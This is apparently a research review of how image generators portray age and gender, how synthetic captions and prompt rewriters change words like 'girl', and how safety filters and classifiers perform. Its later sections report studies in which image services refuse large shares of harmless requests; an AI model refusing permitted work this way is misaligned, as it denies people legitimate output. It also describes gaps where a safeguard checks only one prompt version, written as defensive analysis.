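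Women looked younger for their stated ages than men did. In pictures from FLUX.1-dev, JAM estimated men to be 2.2 years older than stated and women 0.7 years older, a gap of about 1.5 years. In pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, it estimated men to be 0.3 years younger than stated and women 1.1 years younger, a gap of about 0.8 years. Part of each gap may come from JAM itself, because it is less accurate for women.

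The study can't separate the two sources of error. Each measured error is a sum:

estimated age − stated age = (apparent age − stated age) + (estimated age − apparent age)

The first term is the generator's error and the second is the estimator's. Without people's judgements of apparent age, only the total is known. The choice of estimator affects that total. For FLUX.1-dev, MiVOLO-D1 judged more than 8–10% of faces to be over 11 years younger than the stated age, and a similar share to be over 11 years older. JAM judged only 2–3% to be that much younger and 3–5% to be that much older.

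For prompt safety, the most useful number would be how often a generated person looks like a minor when the prompt states an age slightly over 18. Novikov and colleagues don't give this number because they grouped their results by decade. They conclude that, without careful filtering, generated portraits are too unreliable for tasks that need precise ages.

### Adjectives

There is much less evidence on "young". Wei and colleagues tested the three age estimators on images requested with "young", "middle-aged" and "old", and counted ages 20 to 39 as correct for "young". Their test shows that FairFace can usually tell the resulting groups apart, but it would count both a woman of 20 and a woman of 39 as correct. For "middle-aged", Kolors, SANA and FLUX tended to draw older-looking people than Qwen and Wan2.1 did. No published study appears to have measured how often "young" with an adult noun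 produces someone who looks under 18.

Adjectives that don't mention age can also change how old the generated people look. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Their prompts described men and women of three racial groups, using either no adjective or one of ten, such as "intelligent" or "unhappy", and they made 200 pictures per prompt with each model. Positive adjectives generally produced younger faces than negative ones, especially for women. The newer model also produced younger faces than the older one for both men and women. Doh and colleagues estimated the ages with FairFace and warn that it could be biased. If FairFace gives lower ages to faces with make-up or smooth skin, it may exaggerate the difference between the models, since the newer model's pictures look more polished.

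Naming an emotion in the prompt had an even larger effect in the audit by Wei and colleagues. Asking for an angry person instead of a person cut the average share of faces aged 20 to 39 from 80% to 40% and raised the share aged 40 to 59 from 8% to 54%. This is a good reason to leave moods and character traits out of the template when testing person words.

### Nouns that don't state an age

Generators draw mostly young adults when a request gives no age. Wei and colleagues tested this with four Western and four Chinese models released between 2023 and 2025. With each model, they made 1,000 portraits of a "person" and 6,000 more across six emotions, which gave 56,000 faces. When the request named no emotion, people who appeared to be 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight models. The total variation distance (TVD) between the ages of the faces and those of the world's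 population ranged from 0.40 for FLUX to 0.67 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Wan2.1. The 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.05 wide, so chance can't explain these results.

The Western and Chinese models hardly differed as groups. Their average TVDs for age were 0.013 apart, and 89% of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. Training on similar web photographs could explain this, but the companies disclose too little about their training data to check.

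Nvidia's SANA was an extreme case. More than 60% of the faces it generated for "person" appeared to be White girls or young women aged 10 to 19. Some of them may have looked 18 or 19, and FairFace may have mistaken some adults for teenagers. Still, a neutral noun in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the picture will show an adult.

Commercial models have similar defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 400 pictures for each of four neutral terms with each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, for a total of 3,200.

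| Term | GPT: average age | GPT: women | Gemini: average age | Gemini: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "human being" | 33.7 | 1% | 24.1 | 87% |
| "individual" | 32.9 | 8% | 25.3 | 90% |
| "person" | 31.2 | 36% | 28.1 | 99% |
| "someone" | 29.0 | 73% | 28.5 | 100% |

Balestri used DeepFace to estimate ages, which averaged 31.7 years for the people in GPT's pictures and 26.5 for those in Gemini's. In GPT's pictures, the average age fell as the share of women rose, which would be consistent with GPT drawing women younger than men. In Gemini's pictures, the average age rose with the share of women, so gender alone can't explain the age differences between terms. DeepFace has low accuracy on generated faces, so differences of a few years between terms deserve little weight.

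Other measurements support the general finding. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), human raters placed 74% of the pictures in a younger age group. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) scored how unevenly generators represent different groups, with 0 meaning an even balance. Before any correction, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 0.20 for age and 0.09 for gender. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro did little better on age, scoring 0.19.

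Prompts that name a job let researchers compare the apparent ages of the women and men in the pictures. For *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) generated pictures of workers with Ideogram and OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024, then checked the 602 usable ones for wrinkles and grey hair.

| Generator | Women with signs of ageing | Men with signs of ageing |
|---|---|---|
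| Ideogram | 29 of 153 (19.0%) | 62 of 138 (44.9%) |
| DALL·E 3 | 1 of 39 (2.6%) | 60 of 272 (22.1%) |
| Both | 30 of 192 (15.6%) | 122 of 410 (29.8%) |

The combined figures understate the difference, which is 14 percentage points overall but 26 for Ideogram and about 20 for DALL·E 3. Most of the women came from Ideogram, which drew more signs of ageing on everyone, while most of the men came from DALL·E 3. An auditor who pools several generators could make the same mistake with "girl" and "boy".

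The women and men also had different jobs. If a generator draws mostly men as professors and mostly women as students, the women will look younger on average, even if it draws female and male professors as equally old. Signs of ageing separate older adults from younger ones, so they can't identify minors.

### "Girl" and "boy"

A search found no published study that put "girl", "boy", "woman" and "man" into the same prompt template and reported how many of the people generated looked under 18. The closest evidence is Wei and colleagues' test of age estimators, which used the words "girl" and "boy" to request children under 10. The test treated the requested age group as the correct answer, so if a generator drew a grown woman for "girl" and FairFace classified her as an adult, this counted as an error by FairFace.

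Wei and colleagues report that FairFace's errors stayed within neighbouring age groups. For "girl" and "boy", the only neighbouring group is 10 to 19, so FairFace must have placed few if any of these people at 20 or over. This suggests that, given a plain portrait request with either word, these eight generators mainly produce children or teenagers, even if websites often use "girl" for adults. The evidence is weak, because the group from 10 to 19 includes adults of 18 and 19, and FairFace may have placed women in their early twenties there too. The requests also named a racial group, which may have made them resemble some captions more than others.

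A direct test would take little work because the pictures already exist. The 40,000 pictures include 100 for each combination of generator, racial group and gender in the youngest age group, or 4,000 for "girl" and 4,000 for "boy". People who hadn't seen the requests could judge whether each person looks under 18. This would be enough to detect a difference of about three percentage points between the two words in the share judged under 18, though only for this one template.

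## What changes when a model rewrites the captions or the prompt

Wei and colleagues' tests suggest that recent generators draw mostly children or teenagers for "girl", although websites often use the word for grown women. One possible reason is that newer generators learned less from websites' own captions, since many developers now use a vision-language model to write new captions for their training images. Many products also use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the generator receives it. Either step can change the word used for a person.

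### Which models use which step

OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made synthetic captions popular in 2023, and by April 2026 the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* described them as the industry standard. Some new datasets use no alt text. *GPIC* (2026) pairs 100 million images with model-written captions because alt text was often missing, noisy or only loosely related to the picture.

To make a synthetic caption, a developer gives a captioning model, or captioner, a picture and an instruction. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) used "Describe the image in detail using one paragraph." Such captions are much longer than most prompts, so the prompts need to be expanded to match. The researchers trained one generator only on long captions and tested it with GenEval, which checks whether pictures show the requested objects, colours and positions. It scored 0.17 out of 1 on the original short prompts,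 0.49 when each prompt was repeated twelve times, and 0.73 when a small language model expanded each prompt into a paragraph. A generator trained only on short captions scored 0.47 on the short prompts and 0.60 on the expanded ones, so training on long captions and expanding the prompts gave the best result.

Several recent models use both rewritten captions and rewritten prompts. The table draws on ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025) and *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), and the i1 report from Princeton University.

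| Model | Training captions | Prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 3.0 | Purpose-built captioners for the later training stages | Yes |
| Z-Image | Model-written tags, short phrases and long descriptions; alt text helps to filter the images | Yes, and the generator trains on rewritten captions |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | Four kinds of generated caption, one of which adds background knowledge | Yes, by a separately trained language model |
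| i1 | Only long synthetic captions | Yes, for every prompt |

*Wan-Image* (2026) describes a similar rewriter that turns a request into 400 to 600 tokens (words or parts of words). *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) describes another as a way to bring users' requests closer to the training captions. If a user writes "girl," the rewriter may therefore replace it with whichever word the captioner tends to use.

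*PromptEnhancer* (2025) points out that training on new captions changes the generator, while a prompt rewriter leaves it unchanged. If a model's weights are public, an auditor can therefore test the generator with and without its rewriter. With a closed product, the auditor may only be able to test the two together.

### The same pictures with different captions

Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, ran an experiment much like the retraining test proposed earlier for age words, but for gender. They selected one million attractive images from LAION, after screening them for sexual and illegal content. They then continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on these images, in the same order each time, and changed only the captions. The project page for *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model* counts more than 39 million synthetic captions. The team compared:

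- the original LAION captions
- long captions from three captioners of increasing size
- captions of about 5, 20, 40 or 60 words, or of a random length for each image
- captions with more randomness in the choice of words
- a new caption each time an image came up in training
- captions in the style of 20 personas, such as a photographer or a biologist

The evaluation of each version used 1,085 subjects at four levels of detail, with ten pictures per prompt, for a total of more than 40,000. The generator trained on the best captioner's captions followed prompts best. But training on long captions made the pictures for short prompts blander and more alike, often with plain grey backgrounds. Varying the caption length at random reduced this problem. More random wording helped a little, new captions for each training pass brought no clear benefit, and the personas made the generator much worse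 at following prompts.

Brack and colleagues think that a generator trained on full descriptions fills in anything a prompt leaves out with the most generic option. If this is also true of age, "girl" in a short prompt could produce a narrower range of ages from such a generator than from one trained on alt text.

The team generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and used FairFace to classify the gender of the people in them. The table gives averages read from the article's bar chart. In the training images, 68% of the people were male.

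| Captions used in the additional training | Male share in the captions | Male share in the output |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 52% |
| Original LAION captions | 41% | 62% |
| Long synthetic captions | 68% | 70% |
| Synthetic captions of random length | 67% | 70% |

Replacing the LAION captions with synthetic ones raised the male share of the output by eight percentage points, although the training pictures were identical. This is good evidence that captions influence what a generator draws, but they don't determine it. Training on LAION captions that were 41% male still moved the output from 52% to 62% male, further from the male share in the captions and closer to the share in the pictures.

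Marking could explain this. As with the mechanics, captions that name only an occupation may accompany mostly pictures of men, and a short prompt most resembles those captions. Brack and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suspect that the pictures have more influence than the captions, and that the text encoder also plays a part. Psychologists didn't fit at all. They were less than 30% male in the training pictures and captions but around 80% male in the output, perhaps because the dataset contained few psychologists.

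The generator had already learned from LAION captions before the experiment, so training from scratch might have produced a larger shift. The study also didn't measure age. But the synthetic captions are public, so a researcher could count how often an image with "girl" in its LAION caption has "woman" in its synthetic one.

### Why some developers keep alt text

Lai and colleagues, whose results for CLIP favoured a mixture of synthetic captions and alt text, also tested mixtures on an image generator. They used the Stable Diffusion 3 design and both short and detailed synthetic captions. They evaluated the generator with GenEval and with DSG, which breaks each prompt into questions about the picture.

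| Training captions | GenEval (out of 100) | DSG (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 62.3 | 72.4 |
| Short synthetic | 66.1 | 73.1 |
| Short synthetic and alt text | 65.5 | 74.2 |
| Detailed synthetic | 59.1 | 73.8 |
| Detailed synthetic and alt text | 67.4 | 74.2 |

Adding alt text to the detailed captions raised the GenEval score by 8.3 points. Adding it to the short captions lowered that score by 0.6 points but improved the DSG score. Lai and colleagues say alt text is more varied. In a random sample of 17,500 images, it mentioned more distinct things than the synthetic captions did, because a single captioning model has a narrower vocabulary than millions of website owners.

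Caption length may explain part of the GenEval gain. GenEval's prompts are short, and alt text would have provided short captions that the training data otherwise lacked. Zeng and colleagues solved the same problem with a rewriter, so developers who use one have less reason to keep alt text.

The case for keeping alt text is stronger for CLIP. When Lai and colleagues trained CLIP only on detailed synthetic captions, it identified 27.3% of the photographs in ImageNet, compared with 65.7% for alt text and 66.2% for both together. In a separate test with short synthetic captions, CLIP did best when about 40–50% of the captions were alt text. Most of the loss from detailed captions seems to be in matching pictures with words, because a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features reached 75.7% with the detailed-caption version and 78.3% with the alt-text version. A generator whose text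 encoder is a CLIP model trained on alt text can therefore inherit websites' use of "girl" even if all the generator's own training captions are synthetic.

Website wording can also enter the new captions through the captioner's instructions. For a set of one billion captions, *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024) gave the captioner each image's alt text and page title and told it to use them as a guide. This helps with brand names, which a picture may not show clearly. But if the alt text used "girl" for a grown woman, the captioner might well repeat the word.

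### How consistently a captioner names people

There is a good argument that model-written captions are making loose age words a problem of the past. Website owners describe people for many different purposes, while a captioning model works from the picture and applies the same habits to every image. Suppose the model writes "girl" for 95% of the 400 children and 10% of the 600 adults in the invented dataset from the first section. The word then labels 380 children and 60 adults, so the adult share of images captioned "girl" falls from 60% to 14%.

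Brack and colleagues' experiment supports this for gender, because their synthetic captions closely matched the pictures. Developers can also tell a captioner what to write. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) kept the captioner the same and changed only its instructions. The new instructions added 3.0 to 3.6 details per caption that a second model could confirm in the picture. A developer could similarly tell a captioner to use "girl" and "boy" only for people who are clearly children.

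But age is harder to judge from a picture than gender, as the disagreements between annotators showed. The 60 adults in the example would mostly be young women who look close to eighteen. The captioner also learned its wording from people. If it reproduces their habits, it might write "girl" for 10% of young women but "boy" for only 2% of young men, so the old difference would shrink but remain.

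Several datasets could also share the same mistakes. *GPIC*, Zeng and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues all used captioners from Alibaba's Qwen family. If one of these models tends to call young women "girls", generators from unrelated developers could learn the same error.

No published study appears to have measured how captioners choose between "girl" and "woman". The closest evidence concerns gender. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open models on more than 800 pictures of people at work whose gender a viewer could not tell. The pictures covered 15 occupations, and the researchers asked the models about each picture in two ways.

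When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used gender-neutral wording. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes stated a gender, usually male, as it did for 80% of the delivery drivers, for example. When the models had to answer "male" or "female", they mostly chose male, even for jobs held mostly by women. They called 88–97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artist was the only occupation that all four models classed as mostly female.

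The same captioner could therefore produce neutral or biased captions depending on its instructions. If asked to describe the scene, it can write "person" when the picture is unclear, but a required age field would force it to choose. Marin-Llobet and colleagues stress that they used the forced choice as a test, not as a model of normal use. They also found that clothing affected the models' internal associations. A nurse's association with women was more than twice as strong in pink scrubs as in blue ones. Toys or a school building might affect a captioner's choice of age word in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

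Their measure of internal associations can't show it either, because its word lists group "girl" with "woman" and "boy" with "man". The researchers say others could replace these lists to study age. Separate lists for children and adults would make that possible.

### What a rewriter does with an ambiguous word

Even with perfect captions, users would still type "girl" for both children and adults, so a prompt rewriter has to handle the ambiguity. In these invented examples, it keeps the word, interprets it as an adult or a child, or asks the user which they meant.

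| Rewriter's action | User's request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the word | "a girl watering tomatoes" | "A girl waters tomato plants in a sunny greenhouse" |
| Settles on an adult | "a girl presenting quarterly sales" | "A woman in her thirties presents quarterly sales in a bright meeting room" |
| Settles on a child | "a girl flying a kite" | "A girl of about eight flies a red kite on a windy hill" |
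| Asks | "a girl playing chess" | A question to the user about whether the player is a child or an adult |

Keeping the word leaves the person's age up to the generator. The request in the second example contains good evidence that the person is an adult, but the rewrite in the third is a guess, since adults fly kites too. Asking the user is the only way to find out what they meant, though it slows people down and works only if the product allows a reply.

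The rewriter's instructions make some of these outcomes more likely. *PromptSMC* (2026) lists three sets of them. One forbids adding objects or attributes, another allows only rephrasing "without changing meaning or adding details", and the third asks for a more detailed description that keeps the original intent. The first two should leave the age open, but the third makes the model more likely to add one. Even rephrasing could change the implied age, because a language model may treat "young woman" as a synonym for "girl". All three require the model to answer with a revised prompt, so it can't ask a question.

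*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes a prompt rewriter that resolves ambiguity and catches unsafe requests before they reach the generator. If one model does both jobs, its assumption about a person's age could affect whether it catches an unsafe request.

Some rewriters learn these choices from examples. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the developers had a language model make detailed image descriptions shorter, vaguer and more colloquial, to imitate what users type, then trained the rewriter to recover the full descriptions. In a second stage, they rewarded it for prompts that led to attractive pictures and matched the user's request. The report doesn't discuss age words, but the rewriter could easily learn a rule for them from this method. If the simplified prompts often contained "girl" where the description had "young woman", it would learn to describe a "girl" as an adult.

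A safeguard that checks only the user's prompt or only the rewritten one can miss a change in a person's age. If it checks only the user's prompt and the rewriter then adds a child's age, the generator receives text that the safeguard never checked. If it checks only the rewritten prompt, the rewriter may already have changed someone the user meant as a child into an adult. Operators should therefore check both versions, and they should never treat a rewriter's description of someone as an adult as evidence of age.

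### Comparing four vocabularies

An auditor can see where words for people change by counting them in alt text and synthetic captions for the same images, and in user prompts and the rewritten versions of those prompts. Without this matching, a difference in the counts could reflect different subjects.

Oh and colleagues compared caption datasets with seven collections of user prompts and measured how much of the prompts' wording also occurred in the captions. They used only about the first 64 words of each caption so that longer captions would not score higher just because they contained more text. Caption length can also skew an audit of person words, because a long caption has room to mention people in the background, so it makes sense to count only the word for the main person.

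This invented table shows how many of every 1,000 texts use each word for the main person.

| Word | Alt text | Synthetic captions | User prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "girl" | 40 | 15 | 60 | 20 |
| "woman" | 50 | 90 | 45 | 85 |
| "boy" | 12 | 12 | 15 | 14 |
| "man" | 60 | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| "person" | 8 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Here users write "girl" four times as often as the captioner does. Among texts that use one of the five words, the total variation distance introduced earlier is 0.31 between user prompts and synthetic captions. Rewriting brings the prompts closer to the training captions, reducing the distance to 0.20, mainly because the rewriter uses "girl" less.

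Changes can cancel out in the totals, so the auditor should also compare each prompt with its rewritten version. Suppose the rewriter changes "girl" to "woman" in 40 of 60 prompts (67%), but "boy" to "man" in only 1 of 15 (7%). Of the other 20 "girl" prompts, 6 now give a child's age and 14 leave the age open. Fifteen prompts are too few for a reliable percentage, and an auditor would need several thousand requests to collect a few dozen with "boy".

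Brack and colleagues' captions can fill the first two columns, and public prompt collections can fill the third. But people who share their prompts may write differently from a product's ordinary users, so an operator should use its own records where privacy rules allow. For the fourth column, the auditor should run each request through the rewriter several times, because the rewriter may choose a different age each time.

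The auditor should test whether changes in wording affect the pictures, because word counts can't show this. For a sample of prompts in which the rewriter changed the age or the word for the person, the auditor should generate pictures from both versions with the rewriter switched off, then have people who haven't seen the prompts judge how old the people in the pictures look.

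## Judging word lists, prompt classifiers and negative prompts

A safeguard's result depends on the meaning it assigns to the words, whether an operator checks the user's prompt, the rewritten prompt or both. Operators can block listed words, score the prompt with a classifier, steer the generator away from a negative prompt, or train the generator to forget a concept they identify by name. All four methods can rely on the assumption that a word like "girl" always means a child.

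### Where the assumption about age enters

Some terms on a word list block a prompt by themselves. Others block it only in combination, such as a sexual term together with a term for a minor. Whoever writes the list of terms for minors has to make assumptions about age. A stated age of nine is unambiguous, but "girl" can refer to a child or an adult, and they must choose whether to treat it as meaning a minor in every prompt or in none.

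A prompt classifier gives each prompt a risk score, and the operator blocks every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. The classifier learns how to treat "girl" from labelled example prompts rather than a written rule, so its assumption about the word comes from whoever labelled them. *InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, explains that services tend to build these classifiers on compact language models such as BERT because the classifiers have to work in real time, and that the models' small size limits their accuracy. A compact model may give too little weight to the surrounding words that would show whether a "girl" is eight or thirty.

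A negative prompt acts during generation. At each step, the generator estimates the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the user's prompt (ε₊) and once with the negative prompt (ε₋), and combines the estimates:

ε = ε₋ + g (ε₊ − ε₋)

The number g sets the strength of the guidance. If g is 1, ε₋ cancels out and the negative prompt has no effect, as happens in fast generators that run without guidance. Larger values push the picture away from whatever the generator associates with the negative prompt. If 60% of the people captioned "girl" in the training data were adults, a negative prompt with that word would push the picture away from young women as well as children. Someone who asked for a woman might get an older one, and the operator could see this error only in the pictures because no request would be refused.

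Researchers now use a plain negative prompt as a baseline. *SP-Guard* (2025) compares its guidance method with one and measures how much each method changes the pictures generated from harmless prompts.

Concept removal alters the generator. In one method that *InGuard* describes, developers choose a target concept and a harmless anchor concept, then train the model until it responds to the target as it would to the anchor. If the target were "girl" and the anchor "person", the training would also change pictures of grown women whom people call girls. It could also fail to change what the model had learned about children from captions that don't contain "girl". Even when the target is less ambiguous, removal can damage related harmless concepts.

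### An invented day of prompts

Suppose a service receives 100,000 prompts in a day, and 4,000 of them ask for a picture that includes a child or teenager, nearly all for harmless purposes such as birthday cards. The service applies stricter checks to prompts about minors, which it identifies only by the word "girl". These numbers are invented.

| | Minor in the requested picture | No minor | Total |
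|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains "girl" | 2,400 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| Prompt doesn't contain "girl" | 1,600 | 92,400 | 94,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The 3,600 prompts about adults are false alarms, and the 1,600 prompts about minors that the rule didn't flag are misses. Two measures summarise the errors:

precision = correct flags / all flags = 2,400 / 6,000 = 40%

recall = correct flags / all prompts about minors = 2,400 / 4,000 = 60%

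The rule classifies about 94.8% of all prompts correctly, but a rule that never flagged anything would classify about 96% correctly. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when few prompts concern minors.

Now suppose the rule stays the same, the same number of prompts concern minors, and only people's use of the word changes.

| How users write | Adult share of "girl" prompts | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
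|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60% | 3,600 | 1,600 | 40% | 60% |
| Fewer call women "girls" | 20% | 600 | 1,600 | 80% | 60% |
| More call women "girls" | 90% | 21,600 | 1,600 | 10% | 60% |
| Fewer use "girl" for minors | 75% | 3,600 | 2,800 | 25% | 30% |

The precision of this rule is always 100% minus the word's adult share, so an auditor who has measured that share in a service's prompts already knows the precision. Recall also depends on how many of the prompts about minors contain the word. To estimate recall, the auditor has to read unflagged prompts, few of which will be misses. In the first version of the example, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about 17 misses.

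The same rule can also treat women and men differently. In the invented caption audit earlier, 44% of the people captioned "girl" looked adult, compared with 12% for "boy", excluding people whose age annotators couldn't judge. If prompts followed the same pattern, a rule that treated both words as signs of a minor would have a precision of 56% for "girl" and 88% for "boy". Nearly all the adults it wrongly flagged as girls would be women.

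A good classifier would treat the word as evidence instead of proof. The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio:

LR = p("girl" | minor) / p("girl" | no minor)

In the first version, "girl" appears in 60% of prompts about minors and 3.75% of the others, a ratio of 16. Seeing the word therefore raises the odds that a prompt is about a minor from 1:24 to 16:24, which gives the 40% precision. When fewer users call women "girls", the ratio is 96 and the odds rise to 4:1. A classifier trained on one group's prompts would therefore misjudge the other group's, even if every training label was correct. The other words in a prompt can reduce the error only if they contain evidence of age.

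### Harmless text that word lists removed

The best-documented word list filtered training text instead of prompts. The builders of C4, a large collection of English web pages for training language models, removed every page that contained any term from a public list of obscene words. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues used software to group 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 topics. Only 16 topics, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other topics concerned medicine, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of pages that a language model classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English.

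The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Among the removed pages that the researchers read, 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were harmless. So most of these removals were correct by the list's own standard, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. Hong and colleagues found that the CLIP filter also removed captions with such words at higher rates, although nobody had trained CLIP to detect offensive text.

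Word lists are also more likely to flag long texts, which have more chances to contain a listed word. The list cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million (about 8%), but from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion (about 21%), so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the remaining ones. This matters for services that expand prompts before checking them. If each word has a one in 10,000 chance of matching the list innocently, a 12-word prompt has a 0.12% chance of a false alarm, while a 500-word rewrite has a chance of about 5%.

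Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to build web datasets. Their advice applies less directly to prompts, because users can see a refusal and complain about it, while people whose web pages are left out of a dataset never find out.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured the effect on women in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They identified about 128,000 mentions of real people in each of five samples of English web pages from August 2024. They looked up each person's gender and origin, then applied several filters to the sentences. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain ethnic minorities in the West.

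| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The C4 list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men from the same group. FastText and profanity-check removed less text overall, but the ratio of the removal rate for women to that for men was larger. Perspective, a service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, removed mentions of women and men at nearly the same rate.

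The filters' developers probably intended some of these removals. Among Western women, the occupation that the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so the table is better evidence of unequal removal than of mistakes. Still, a list that removes text about women more often leaves a model with less to learn about them. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so auditing one classifier is weak evidence about another.

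### Classifiers that react to the name of a group

Commercial classifiers still react to single words. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five text-moderation services from Amazon, Google, Jigsaw, Microsoft and OpenAI. They tested hate speech, so their error rates don't apply to image prompts, but their method can be used to test image prompts too.

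The services made different compromises between false alarms and misses. On one collection of mostly implicit hate speech, Google's service flagged 39.1% of the harmless texts and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones. Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, which can explain part of such a difference. It also means that an operator can make almost any classifier look good by reporting only one of these rates.

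To find out why harmless texts were flagged, the researchers measured how much each word contributed to the score, then read a sample. Depending on the service, 6–27% of the false alarms were neutral sentences in which a group's name had raised the score.

They also replaced a word for a marginalised group with one for a dominant group, left the rest of the sentence unchanged, and compared the scores. Words for gay, lesbian and transgender people raised the scores most consistently. Words for women had a comparatively small effect, so a classifier doesn't necessarily penalise text about women. The test compared women with men and doesn't show how age affects a classifier's scores.

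### Harmless requests that image services refused

Image generators refuse many harmless requests that sound risky. For *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,800 such prompts in nine categories and then to rewrite them as harmful ones. This table shows the share of prompts in the sexual-content category that each system refused.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
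|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| DALL-E 3 through its programming interface | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% |

The four commercial systems stopped nearly all the harmful requests but also refused many harmless ones. Across all categories, systems that were safer on harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898).

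These rates would be much lower for everyday prompts, because Cheng and colleagues kept only harmless prompts that another model often refused. But when harmful requests are rare, even a modest false alarm rate can make most refusals wrong. If a service with the last commercial system's error rates received 20 of these risky-sounding prompts for every harmful one, it would refuse about 6.9 harmless prompts for each harmful one it stopped. Only about 13% of its refusals would be justified.

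The study tested whole systems, so it can't show how many errors came from checking the prompt. FLUX1.1 Pro relies on checking the finished picture, while DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3 check both text and pictures. The meaning of the request doesn't easily explain some refusals. Among prompts about illegal activities, the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused 74% of the harmless ones, including one about a video game, but only 67% of the harmful ones.

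Safeguards can also block ordinary requests. *SPOT* (2026) reports that two prompt classifiers, LatentGuard and GuardT2I, frequently blocked captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. *CuRe* (2025), which tests how well generators depict different cultures, got pictures from DALL-E 3 for 94.75% of requests about architecture but only 33.5% of those about people. It attributes the missing pictures to safety filters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a picture for 98.82% of the requests about people, so nearly all of these prompts could be illustrated.

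Refusal rates still vary widely between newer products. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 refused 44.0% of the prompts about race and 19.0% of those about professions. It refused a neutral prompt about Bangladesh's social environment toward women on all three attempts. The cause could be the country, the topic, the word "women" or a combination, and only a word-swap test could show which.

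None of these studies measured how often a safeguard misclassifies an adult described as a "girl" as a child. Such errors are plausible, because the studies show that words in harmless requests can trigger filters.

### How OpenAI's image filter changed the captions

A filter can affect person words even if it never processes text. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) described how the company had removed violent and sexual pictures from its training data using classifiers that analyzed only the pictures. OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all such pictures, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

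To check for side effects, OpenAI trained one generator on the unfiltered data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. The company then counted words in the captions and found that "woman" was 14% less frequent after filtering and "man" 6% less frequent.

OpenAI suggested two causes: the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may be biased. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* gave the same explanations for why women were over-represented in the sexual images its filters removed. The word counts can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first were the whole explanation, a perfectly accurate filter would still remove more images of women than of men.

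OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each, and calculated

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight was 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so it counted four times. After this correction, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about one percent. OpenAI also fine-tuned a generator with the weights, and it behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples the company had found.

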